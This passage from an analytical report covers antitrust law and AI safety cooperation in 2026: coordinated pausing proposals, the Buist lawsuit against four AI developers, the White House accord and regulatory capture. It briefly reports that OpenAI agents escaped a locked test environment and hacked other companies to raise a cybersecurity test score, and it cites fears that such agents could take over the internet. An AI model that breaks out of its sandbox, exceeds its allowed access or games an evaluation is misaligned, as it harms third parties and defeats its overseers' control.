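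The companies denied the charges and settled in 1969 without a trial, so no court decided whether they had broken the law. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential information about them. The patent pool had looked public-spirited, and sharing can spread a good device faster, but a company that must share every invention with its rivals gains little by inventing first. Frontier developers that pool all their safety methods could similarly weaken their own incentives to develop new ones.

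The European case concerned diesel cars, whose engines produce nitrogen oxides. Manufacturers can remove these by injecting a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust. Cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly uses more AdBlue, so the car needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. From June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the size of AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills, and exchanged their assumptions about average consumption, according to *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter to the companies from the European Commission's competition department.

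BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen met to discuss a technology they had to develop anyway, and they did not fix car prices. The Commission objected because the companies learned from these contacts what to expect from each other on cleaning exhaust beyond the legal minimum. EUbusiness reports that the Commission classed the conduct as an infringement by object, so it did not have to prove actual effects on the market. Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021) puts the fines on BMW and Volkswagen at €875 million. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. The Commission had never before fined companies solely for colluding to restrict technical development.

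The competition department also listed eight kinds of cooperation that it saw no reason to investigate further. The companies had jointly developed software for dosing AdBlue, but each adapted it to its own cars. They had agreed on minimum quality requirements for parts, which any of them could exceed. They had standardized the tank opening so that drivers could use any bottle or pump, and this had no apparent effect on how well the cars cleaned their exhaust. They shared only anonymous totals of expected demand to plan a refilling network. They could also prepare a joint position on future legislation, as long as they did not use it to coordinate what they sold.

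These distinctions apply fairly well to AI. Developers that adopt a minimum set of safety tests, and stay free to run harder ones, resemble the carmakers with their common requirements for parts. If they agreed not to test more than the law requires, they would be closer to the carmakers that coordinated their tanks.

Both cases show that an agreement about technical progress can break competition law even if it does not cover prices. Neither shows how a court would treat a pause for safety. The carmakers allegedly delayed, or agreed not to compete on, equipment that protected the public, so competition would have served public health. A pause would delay a technology that might harm the public.

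### AI cooperation from lowest risk to highest

The best-known proposal for a joint pause is *Coordinated pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and any developer whose model failed would stop work on it. The other developers would hear of the failure and stop work on similar models. They would all resume only after the danger had been investigated and they had met agreed safety thresholds.

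Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead assesses their antitrust risk. The table ranks them alongside other kinds of cooperation under American law. The ranking applies only if the developers do nothing beyond what the first column describes.

| Arrangement | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pause required by law | Very low | Each developer is obeying the law |
| Voluntary pause | Low | Nobody has made a commitment |
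| Restricted access under Project Glasswing | Low | One developer chooses its own customers |
| Joint testing of released models | Low | Each developer still decides what to sell |
| Threat information shared through the Frontier Model Forum | Low to moderate | The risk depends on what members disclose |
| Joint testing of unreleased models | Moderate | Testers learn about a rival's future products |
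| Pause triggered by a shared auditor | High | One developer's failed test stops another's work |
| Direct pausing agreement | Highest | Rivals promise one another to limit development and supply |

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic used their own internal evaluations to test each other's models, but only models that were already public. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may explain this limit. Access to an unreleased model could reveal what a rival will soon sell and perhaps when. An independent laboratory could reduce this risk by testing both models and giving each developer only its own results, plus any warning it urgently needed from the other's results. But the developers would lose some of the technical exchange that makes direct cooperation useful.

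The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit whose members, as Felstead listed them in 2025, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced an agreement for members to share safety information, though Felstead notes that very few details are public. If Google warned the others about a phrase that makes several models give instructions for a nerve agent, it would reveal almost nothing about its business. If it added that fixing the flaw would delay its next model by six weeks, a rival could use that to plan its own release. Google might still need to share the estimate if every model had the flaw and the developers had to publish their fixes together, but most warnings would not require it.

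Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually capable at hacking, before anyone released similar tools widely. The partners, which included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, could use it to find and repair flaws in their software. A company may generally choose its own customers, so limiting access this way carries little risk under section 1 of the Sherman Act. The risk would be much higher if Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to restrict their most capable models to the same list of customers, or if a partner persuaded Anthropic to refuse access to one of the partner's competitors.

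The versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme differ mainly in what each developer has promised, and to whom. Suppose Alder's model fails a test and Birch has a similar model that passed. In the voluntary version, Birch faces public pressure to stop but decides for itself. If a law requires Birch to stop, obeying it isn't conspiracy, although government involvement short of a legal requirement raises separate questions about immunity. In a direct agreement, Birch has promised Alder to stop, and Felstead thinks a court could condemn that promise per se as a restriction of output.

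The shared auditor is harder to classify. Birch and Alder each sign a contract with the auditor but make no promises to each other. Felstead thinks that objective tests and an independent auditor would help them argue that a court should apply the rule of reason, but that the arrangement would still work like a joint restriction. It also resembles *Interstate Circuit*, in which each film distributor knew that the others had received the same demands. If Birch signs because it knows Alder has accepted identical terms, a court could infer an agreement between them. Felstead also asks whether the auditor could act as a standards organization, which has some statutory protection, but does not settle the question.

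OpenAI's published charter commits it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. This promise combines a unilateral pause with a joint one. OpenAI could stop competing by itself, but assisting a rival would presumably require the rival's consent, and the charter says that OpenAI will work out the details in individual agreements. Felstead concludes that carrying out the promise could violate section 1, though the charter is too vague to determine when it would.

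### Why an effective pause is easy to prove

Each developer would be tempted to break a pause and, as in the capability race described earlier, a bare promise would not be enough to stop them if leads last. Developers would therefore need inspections, penalties, and clear rules for when a pause starts and ends. Felstead points out that these features would also help plaintiffs prove that an agreement exists and what its terms are. For example, a contract that fines Birch for training a model during a pause would leave little doubt that Birch had agreed to pause.

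Developers could make an agreement harder to prove by keeping it vague, but then it would probably fail, because neither Alder nor Birch could check whether the other had stopped. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked developers to pause large training runs for six months, and none did. Felstead says this was because they weren't confident that others would follow. In 2026 the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, wrote that it expected the company to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too.

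A plaintiff must prove more than the existence of an agreement, and detailed terms can help the defendants contest the rest of the case. For example, a contract might stop only models that fail a published test, last at most 60 days and let an outside reviewer end it early. Under the rule of reason, the developers could use those terms to argue that the pause goes no further than safety requires. Under the per se rule, the same terms would not help them. A developer deciding whether to sign would therefore need to know which rule a court will apply, and nobody can predict that with confidence.

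### Notification, review letters and guidelines

Congress has already reduced the legal risk of joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the FTC, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of the usual triple damages. Felstead thinks joint safety tests and exchanges of technical benchmarks would probably qualify.

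The act doesn't cover most kinds of pause. It excludes agreements that restrict what members sell or distribute, so it wouldn't cover a joint delay in releases. It also generally excludes restrictions on members' other research, so an agreement to stop training would face the same problem. The main protection applies only to people making or performing a contract, so informal cooperation may not qualify. Felstead proposes that Congress add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, with a time limit and outside review.

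The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 has given companies stronger protection when they share information about cyberattacks, because it exempts some exchanges from antitrust law. A warning about hackers who use an AI model might qualify, but one about a model that deceives its testers might not. Congress passed the law for ten years and at first extended it only briefly when it expired in 2025, which made it a poor basis for long-term plans. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption, which Felstead supports, for information and assistance about the risks of frontier models. The draft would protect a warning more clearly than a promise to stop training.

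Developers can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter. The department may reply that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't state its intentions. Felstead suggests that this last reply may have discouraged developers from applying, since they would have drawn attention to their plan and learned nothing. Even a favourable letter describes only the department's present intention, and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

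New guidelines might be the fastest way to reassure everyone at once. The Justice Department and the FTC issued guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. The old guidelines included "safety zones" for collaborations that were very unlikely to harm competition. One covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. With five leading American developers, a project between two of them would leave exactly three outside, so it might qualify. A project among three would not qualify unless a Chinese or smaller developer counted as a substitute. Felstead therefore doubts that the old limits would help frontier developers much. The safety zones also would not have protected an agreement that was illegal per se.

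In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC opened a joint inquiry into replacing the guidelines. They invited comments until April on which kinds of collaboration and which new technologies needed guidance. Felstead reports that several respondents asked the agencies to protect safety cooperation between AI developers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) said the revision was still under way in July. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The agencies appear not to have published draft or final guidelines by November.

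The agencies could promise in guidelines to analyse a pause under the rule of reason, but courts would not have to agree. If *Professional Engineers* prevents a court from counting safety as a benefit, guidelines cannot change that.

### Exemption or guidance?

By autumn 2026 the disagreement had moved from legal journals to Congress. In September, Gold (2026) reported an attempt to legislate an exemption in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Leaders of several developers also made public statements about pacing that month. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. "Moat" is business slang for whatever protects a company from competitors.

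In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow new AI capabilities needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. Their answers, published without names, are useful for their arguments but not a survey of the profession.

One group thought existing law was enough. One contributor argued that the government should regulate dangerous models directly, because developers had shown they could not be relied on to put safety first. Another accepted that the lack of an antitrust exemption might discourage some useful cooperation, but thought a standards organization could deal with safety under existing law. Evan Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

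Contributors who wanted guidance thought uncertainty could be a problem even if most cooperation was lawful. They favoured prompt review letters, which could reassure developers and set limits. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition. At least one was also open to an exemption, and thought any explicit coordination needed either an exemption or guidance to avoid a slippery slope.

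Contributors disagreed most sharply over whether courts may consider safety at all. Some expected courts to identify genuine safety cooperation under the rule of reason. One replied that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids weighing lost competition against safety, and that judges who did so could soon be asked to consider many other social goals. This contributor still preferred guidance to an exemption, because agencies can withdraw bad guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a bad law.

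That preference makes sense for joint testing and warnings about threats, which are probably lawful already, but less sense for a binding pause. If safety cannot justify a restriction in court, guidance would at most stop the federal agencies from suing, and developers would still face private claims for triple damages. Congress could remove that risk with an exemption, or it could require the pause itself, which would make the agreement unnecessary.

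An exemption would also be much easier to abuse. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, doubted the sincerity of companies that sought more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The request is weak evidence of motive, though, because a sincere developer might well want both just as an insincere one would, since a joint pause could start sooner than regulation. The terms a developer is willing to accept would be better evidence. A developer that wanted only safety should have little objection to an exemption that expires after a year, does not cover prices or customers, and gives an outsider the power to end the pause.

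## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI and the lawsuit against them

Anthropic requested an exemption after executives at several frontier developers had warned over the summer that AI might be advancing too fast to control. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing and training their successors. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Claude was by then writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, and Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

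On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, a decision it apparently made alone.

A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the advance of AI capabilities without stopping development. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing. They did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they wrote that developers faced "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The next day Altman told reporters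 that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and that he had discussed the need to slow development with White House officials.

On September 12, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that developers must slow down. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that behaved as badly as OpenAI's but were more capable could take over the entire internet. He believed an extra year or two of safety research before models became that powerful could greatly reduce the danger.

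His plan had three steps, which developers and governments did not have to take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei wrote that some of this would be legally difficult and would need government support.
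- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, all replied in agreement the same day, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements, but wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) dates that remark to two days after the essay. The day after it, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and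 Google DeepMind for several weeks.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On September 18, six days after the essay, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They ask for triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

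The plaintiffs allege that the four companies violated section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. Stan quotes the plaintiffs' description of the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Their evidence consists of executives' public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies as the acceptance, and have no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings.

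The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. *Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach* (So, 2026) reports that they also do not object to companies lobbying for regulation or asking for an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies control its safety. The two sides therefore seem to agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about whether competitors may decide together what to do about it.

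The public evidence is much thinner for SpaceXAI than for the other three:

| Company | July statement | September 12 | Talks that Lehane confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei and several co-founders signed | Amodei published the essay | Took part |
| OpenAI | Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki signed, and the company helped with the wording | Altman replied in agreement | Took part |
| Google | DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment signed | Hassabis replied in agreement | Took part through DeepMind |
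| SpaceXAI | Axios and Nolan mention no signatory | Musk replied in agreement | Lehane did not mention it |

Meta's chief scientist signed the July statement too, but the plaintiffs did not sue Meta. They evidently don't think a signature is enough to make a company part of the agreement.

The four companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment. As of early December, they appear not to have published a defence, and the court appears not to have ruled on the complaint. The defences discussed here are therefore ones the companies could raise, except where an executive made the point before the suit.

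### Did anyone make a commitment?

The plaintiffs can argue that Amodei proposed a common scheme to his competitors, that three of them accepted within a day, and that OpenAI then said it would go ahead. Under *Interstate Circuit*, knowingly accepting such an invitation can be enough to establish an agreement. If a court reads the replies as promises, the plaintiffs have direct evidence of an agreement and don't need plus factors.

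But people often endorse a plan without promising to carry it out. The companies could say that their executives agreed with Amodei about the danger and what the industry and governments ought to do. Before the suit, Amodei had written that some of the coordination would need government support. His proposal looks less like a concluded agreement because it could not fully begin until the government acted.

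Altman's remark weakens this defence less than the plaintiffs suggest. He said OpenAI would start on "the work of providing this confidence", which could equally mean joint limits on training or letting outsiders inspect its safety practices. A promise to delay OpenAI's next model if Google and Anthropic delayed theirs would be much harder to describe as a discussion of policy.

Lehane's confirmation is probably the plaintiffs' best evidence, because it shows that three of the defendants were in private contact before the essay appeared. But it doesn't show what they discussed. Working together on tests for dangerous capabilities would require weeks of contact without any promise to slow down. The agendas and notes of those talks would be stronger evidence than public statements, but the plaintiffs can get them only if the complaint survives a motion to dismiss.

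On a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs can rely on more than parallel conduct. But as in *Twombly*, the conduct has an obvious alternative explanation. Executives who had watched AI agents break into other companies might each have decided that AI was moving too fast. A judge could reasonably let the case proceed against the three companies that held talks and dismiss the claim against SpaceXAI.

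### What the companies would have agreed to

The September statements contain no date, no maximum rate of progress and no list of models. If Google had planned to release a model in November and released it in December, nobody could tell from the statements whether it had kept an agreement, broken one or finished late. Amodei wrote that pacing would not mean halting training or technical progress, and that progress would "still seem fast".

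The plaintiffs do not have to prove the exact terms of an agreement. Rivals who agree to raise prices break the law even if they never settle on an amount, and by the same reasoning an agreement to improve products more slowly could be illegal even if it sets no specific pace. The plaintiffs can also point to Amodei's argument that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to faster rivals, but if all of them slow down, customers have no faster rival to switch to. A cartel's restriction of output works the same way.

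Still, the vagueness of the alleged agreement is a practical problem for the plaintiffs, because each developer would want a way to check that its rivals had slowed down too. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, but in September only Anthropic had committed to them in his plan. The companies could have made an agreement without a measurable limit or a way to detect cheating, but there is little reason to expect that they would have kept it.

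### Did progress slow?

The plaintiffs sued six days after the essay was published. Developers spend months training and testing a model, so any slowdown would hardly have had time to affect what subscribers received. Releases continued afterwards. OpenAI's newest public model in late July was GPT-5.6 Sol, and by November Epoch AI was comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2.

The defendants could have had an agreement and still kept releasing models, since the plaintiffs allege only that progress would be "slower than competition would otherwise produce". To test that claim, an economist would need to estimate how fast the companies would have moved without the alleged agreement. Suppose the average time between major releases rose from 60 days to 80 at the four defendants, and from 60 to 70 at developers outside the alleged agreement. A chip shortage or something else that affected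 all developers might explain 10 of the defendants' 20 extra days, but the defendants would still have to explain the other 10.

Pauses in AI development might have a good explanation other than collusion. OpenAI paused training in July because of the Hugging Face breach, and Fortune reported on September 26 that it was pausing again after another escape. Government action had also slowed some releases before the alleged agreement. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. An economist who used that summer as the baseline would be comparing the autumn with an unusually slow period and could miss a real slowdown.

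OpenAI's pauses also suggest that a company may slow down without an agreement with its rivals. The July signatories wrote that competition discouraged any company from slowing down alone. If that were always true, a slowdown by one company would be evidence that it had assurances from its rivals. But OpenAI's response to the July breach suggests that a serious enough accident can also make a developer stop.

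### The subscribers' losses

The subscribers say they are harmed because they will keep paying the same price for products that improve more slowly. American antitrust law recognizes this harm, since a worse product at the same price resembles a price increase. A Claude subscriber who sues Anthropic has also paid the defendant directly, so *Illinois Brick* is much less of an obstacle than in the ChatGPT subscribers' case against Microsoft.

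Putting a number on the loss is harder. Suppose competition would make a subscription worth $1 more to a customer each month, and that an agreement cut the improvement to $0.80. The customer would be $0.20 worse off in the first month, $0.40 in the second, and so on. Over n months the total loss is

0.20 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 0.10 × n(n + 1)

The damages come to almost nothing after six days and $15.60 after a year, or $46.80 once a court triples them. The total depends entirely on two rates of improvement that nobody can observe, one of which is the rate there would have been without the agreement.

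The companies can therefore argue, as Microsoft did in the other subscribers' case, that the injury was speculative when the plaintiffs sued. The dismissal of the antitrust claim in that case is little guide to the outcome of *Buist* unless the judge relied on that ground. A *Buist* defendant whose own user terms require arbitration would also have a stronger basis for requesting it than Microsoft, which relied on OpenAI's terms.

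The plaintiffs can seek an injunction without showing past losses, because the Clayton Act allows them to sue over threatened ones. They would still have to prove that an agreement existed and threatened to harm them, and specify what the judge should order. A ban on discussing release dates or training limits would be fairly easy to write. But the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down independently, so all four could obey the injunction and still release models more slowly.

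### Does asking for a waiver show guilt?

According to Stan, the plaintiffs cite the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to proceed without a waiver as evidence of intent. The companies had no waiver, Congress had not passed an exemption, and no agency had ordered them to do anything.

This argument combines statements from two companies. Anthropic's chief executive thought certain conversations needed a waiver, while OpenAI's thought some work did not. If they meant different activities, both could have been right, and neither would have knowingly broken the law. The sequence would be more damaging if Anthropic's lawyers had said a particular discussion needed a waiver and the company had held it anyway.

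The request also doesn't help much in deciding whether the companies had already agreed to slow down. A company that had joined an unlawful slowdown might want protection, but so would one that had stayed out on its lawyers' advice. If anything, the cautious company seems more likely to publish such a request, since members of a secret cartel rarely announce that their plan may be illegal.

The exemption's breadth is more informative. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for conversations about safety, while the broad exemption that Law360 described would cover a coordinated slowdown. A company that only wanted to compare dangerous test results would need the narrow waiver. Requesting the broad exemption would show that a company wanted to restrict development jointly, but not that anyone had started doing so. American law generally protects companies that petition the government, and the plaintiffs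 say they aren't challenging the petition itself.

### Washington's first answer

On September 15, three days after the essay, FTC chair Ferguson said he doubted the companies' sincerity. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He saw the regulations that such companies wanted as barriers to new competitors, and said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when they also wanted an antitrust exemption.

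Combining regulation with an exemption could protect the existing developers from competition. Suppose a new rule required every developer to spend $500 million a year on safety, and an exemption let the existing developers agree to release fewer models. The resulting higher profits might normally attract a newcomer, but the rule would make entry more expensive. Ferguson's argument therefore shows why the package could be dangerous, but it doesn't show why the companies wanted it.

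President Donald Trump also rejected the calls for regulation. The Associated Press reported that he described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

These reactions are evidence against one kind of collusion between companies and government, in which officials agree to protect the leading developers in return for a slowdown. The developers asked for protection, and the officials who responded opposed it in public. Those officials could still have agreed to it privately, but anyone who alleges a secret arrangement should be able to point to something the companies received, such as a promise not to prosecute.

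### The White House "constitution"

Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump signed an accord with many of the same companies. The other signatories included Amodei, Musk, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the heads of Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. The description "It's almost like a constitution", quoted in CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), gave the document its nickname.

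The accord's four voluntary steps include setting up strong internal controls, working with an independent external auditor to check them, and having a committee of the company's board review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it after consulting the industry.

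All four *Buist* defendants had now joined a common written document, but its reported terms concern audits and controls, not the speed of development, so it does not seem to be the commitment that the plaintiffs needed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and self-police. Trump said of AI that day that "we can't stifle it", according to *'We can't stifle it'* (Kinnard, 2026). Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", which suggests he did not think the developers had already settled the matter among themselves.

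The accord itself apparently gave its signatories no exemption or exclusive right, so whether it favours them depends on later decisions. An external audit costs a large developer little compared with its spending on compute, but could burden a small one if Congress made it compulsory. Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the enterprise. If the signatories chose its members and the committee then advised on contracts or rules, they would have an advantage over other developers.

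Lina Khan, who led the FTC before Ferguson, dismissed the accord on October 4. She compared it with social media companies' promises a decade earlier to police themselves, which she considered a failure, and called on Congress to legislate, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Unlike the subscribers in *Buist*, who fear that the companies will restrain themselves jointly, Khan fears that they will not do enough.

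In the week of the accord, the FTC also confirmed a broad investigation of several AI companies for possible deception or harm to consumers. A government protecting those companies would have little obvious reason to investigate them. Khan advised treating reports of the investigation "with a huge grain of salt", because Ferguson had said that Trump alone decided what the agency would do. She may be right that the investigation will come to nothing. But if investigating counts as a cover for collusion, and not investigating would have counted as collusion too, the decision to investigate cannot be evidence either way. The subpoenas the FTC issues and the penalties it seeks would be better evidence than its announcement.

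### A limit that developers could measure

On November 30 Altman and Brockman made a proposal that came closer to definite terms. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they wanted developers to agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

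Their suggested yardstick, which came from Pachocki, was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would presumably be a minimum that developers could not go below without approval.

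Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that limiting perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. That makes sense, because a developer could train its model to write much better software while its prediction of text stayed the same or got worse, so the model would become more powerful without exceeding the limit.

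For antitrust purposes, a measurable limit is more useful than the September proposals but also riskier, because rivals and courts could tell whether a developer had complied. If several developers accepted a common floor, plaintiffs would no longer have to work out what "pacing" meant. The FTC might also treat the proposal as an invitation to collude, although Altman and Brockman addressed the public as well as their rivals.

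Kaplan's reply is modest evidence against the agreement alleged in *Buist*. If Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed on a limit in September, they would have had little need to argue in December about how to measure one. They might still have agreed to slow down first and work out the details later, but then their rivals would have had no reliable way to tell whether either company was slowing down.

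## Ordinary regulation and regulatory capture

If Congress had imposed the perplexity limit that Altman and Brockman proposed, the developers would not have needed to agree on one, because each would have had to obey the law. Regulation can slow a whole industry, or keep firms out of it, without any collusion.

Ordinary regulation has five features that outsiders can check. A legislature or agency has legal authority to make the rule, and it gives public reasons. The rule applies to everyone who meets its conditions. Outsiders can comment before it takes effect, and courts can strike it down afterwards. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual American procedure, notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and must consider them before it issues the final version. An official who privately asks a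 developer to delay a model takes none of these steps.

General application is the easiest feature of ordinary regulation to fake. A rule for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power names no company, but its drafters may know exactly which five it covers. The threshold is legitimate if larger training runs produce more dangerous models. An exemption for developers founded before 2022 would be much harder to justify.

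### How a fair rule can shrink a market

Suppose a rule requires every AI company to hire auditors and keep safety records, which costs each company $5 million a year. A firm with $50 million in revenue would spend 10 percent of it on compliance, while a firm with $10 billion would spend 0.05 percent. The legislature could protect small firms by exempting those with less than $500 million in revenue.

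| Yearly revenue | Share spent without the exemption | Share spent with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 0% |
| $499 million | 1% | 0% |
| $501 million | 1% | 1% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The exemption removes the burden from the smallest firm, but a firm's profit drops when its revenue reaches $500 million. A firm that earns 10 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue would have to reach $550 million in revenue before it earned more than it did just below the threshold. A slow-growing firm might stay small or sell itself to a larger one. The drop hardly matters to a company growing as fast as Anthropic, whose reported run rate rose more than sevenfold between the end of 2025 and August 2026.

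A $5 million rule also can't explain why there are so few frontier developers. In the earlier worked example, six developers each had a fixed cost of $2.5 billion a year, and the rule would add only 0.2 percent to that. A rule that cost each of them $500 million would raise the fixed cost to $3 billion. The formula then gives √(90/3), or about 5.5, so only five could stay in the market.

Licences restrict entry more directly. A government can cap their number, as New York City did with taxis in 1937, or issue them slowly. An established developer can keep selling its old model while it waits for approval of a new one, but a newcomer may have nothing else to sell. If the newcomer spends $200 million a month on staff and rented chips, a three-month wait adds $600 million to the cost of entry.

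Export controls exclude firms by location. The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, which may help explain why the five developers with the most computing power are all American. The controls can't explain why there are only five, because other American companies are allowed to buy the same chips. The controls may also reduce concentration among chipmakers. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the technology adviser Eric Miller argues that they prompted Beijing to spend billions on a chip industry of its own.

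### Why companies might want to be regulated

A rule that hurts small firms may do so by accident or by design. The economist George Stigler thought it was usually by design. In 1971 he argued that industries usually seek out their own regulation, and that it mainly serves them. His examples included occupational licences and state limits on truck weights, which protected railways from competition.

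Stigler argued that regulatory capture happens because a few companies often have much more at stake than anyone else. Suppose a rule costs 100 million subscribers $1 a year each and brings five developers $20 million each. Any developer would pay a lobbyist $1 million to defend the rule, but few subscribers would spend an afternoon opposing it to save $1. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that officials who know little about AI ask for advice from those who know most, often the dominant companies.

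The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that a firm can profit from an increase in its own costs if its rivals' costs rise more. Suppose a rule adds $1 to a large developer's monthly cost of serving each customer and $4 to its smaller rivals' costs, and prices rise by $3. The large developer earns $2 more on each customer it keeps, and its rivals earn $1 less. A developer that tried to drive out rivals by cutting prices would have to lose money first, but it profits from a rule like this immediately.

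Rules like this can also attract support from people with no money at stake. The economist Bruce Yandle called the pattern "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983, after laws that closed American liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers liked having one day a week without legal competition. The two groups never had to speak to each other. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the idea to AI, arguing that campaigners' warnings can lead lawmakers to focus on harms and controls, which gives industry lobbyists a chance to shape the rules.

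Yandle's theory explains how a coalition can pass a law, but the Baptists may still be right. If frontier models could help someone make a biological weapon, a rule that prevented it might be worth having even if it made Anthropic richer.

### What would prove capture

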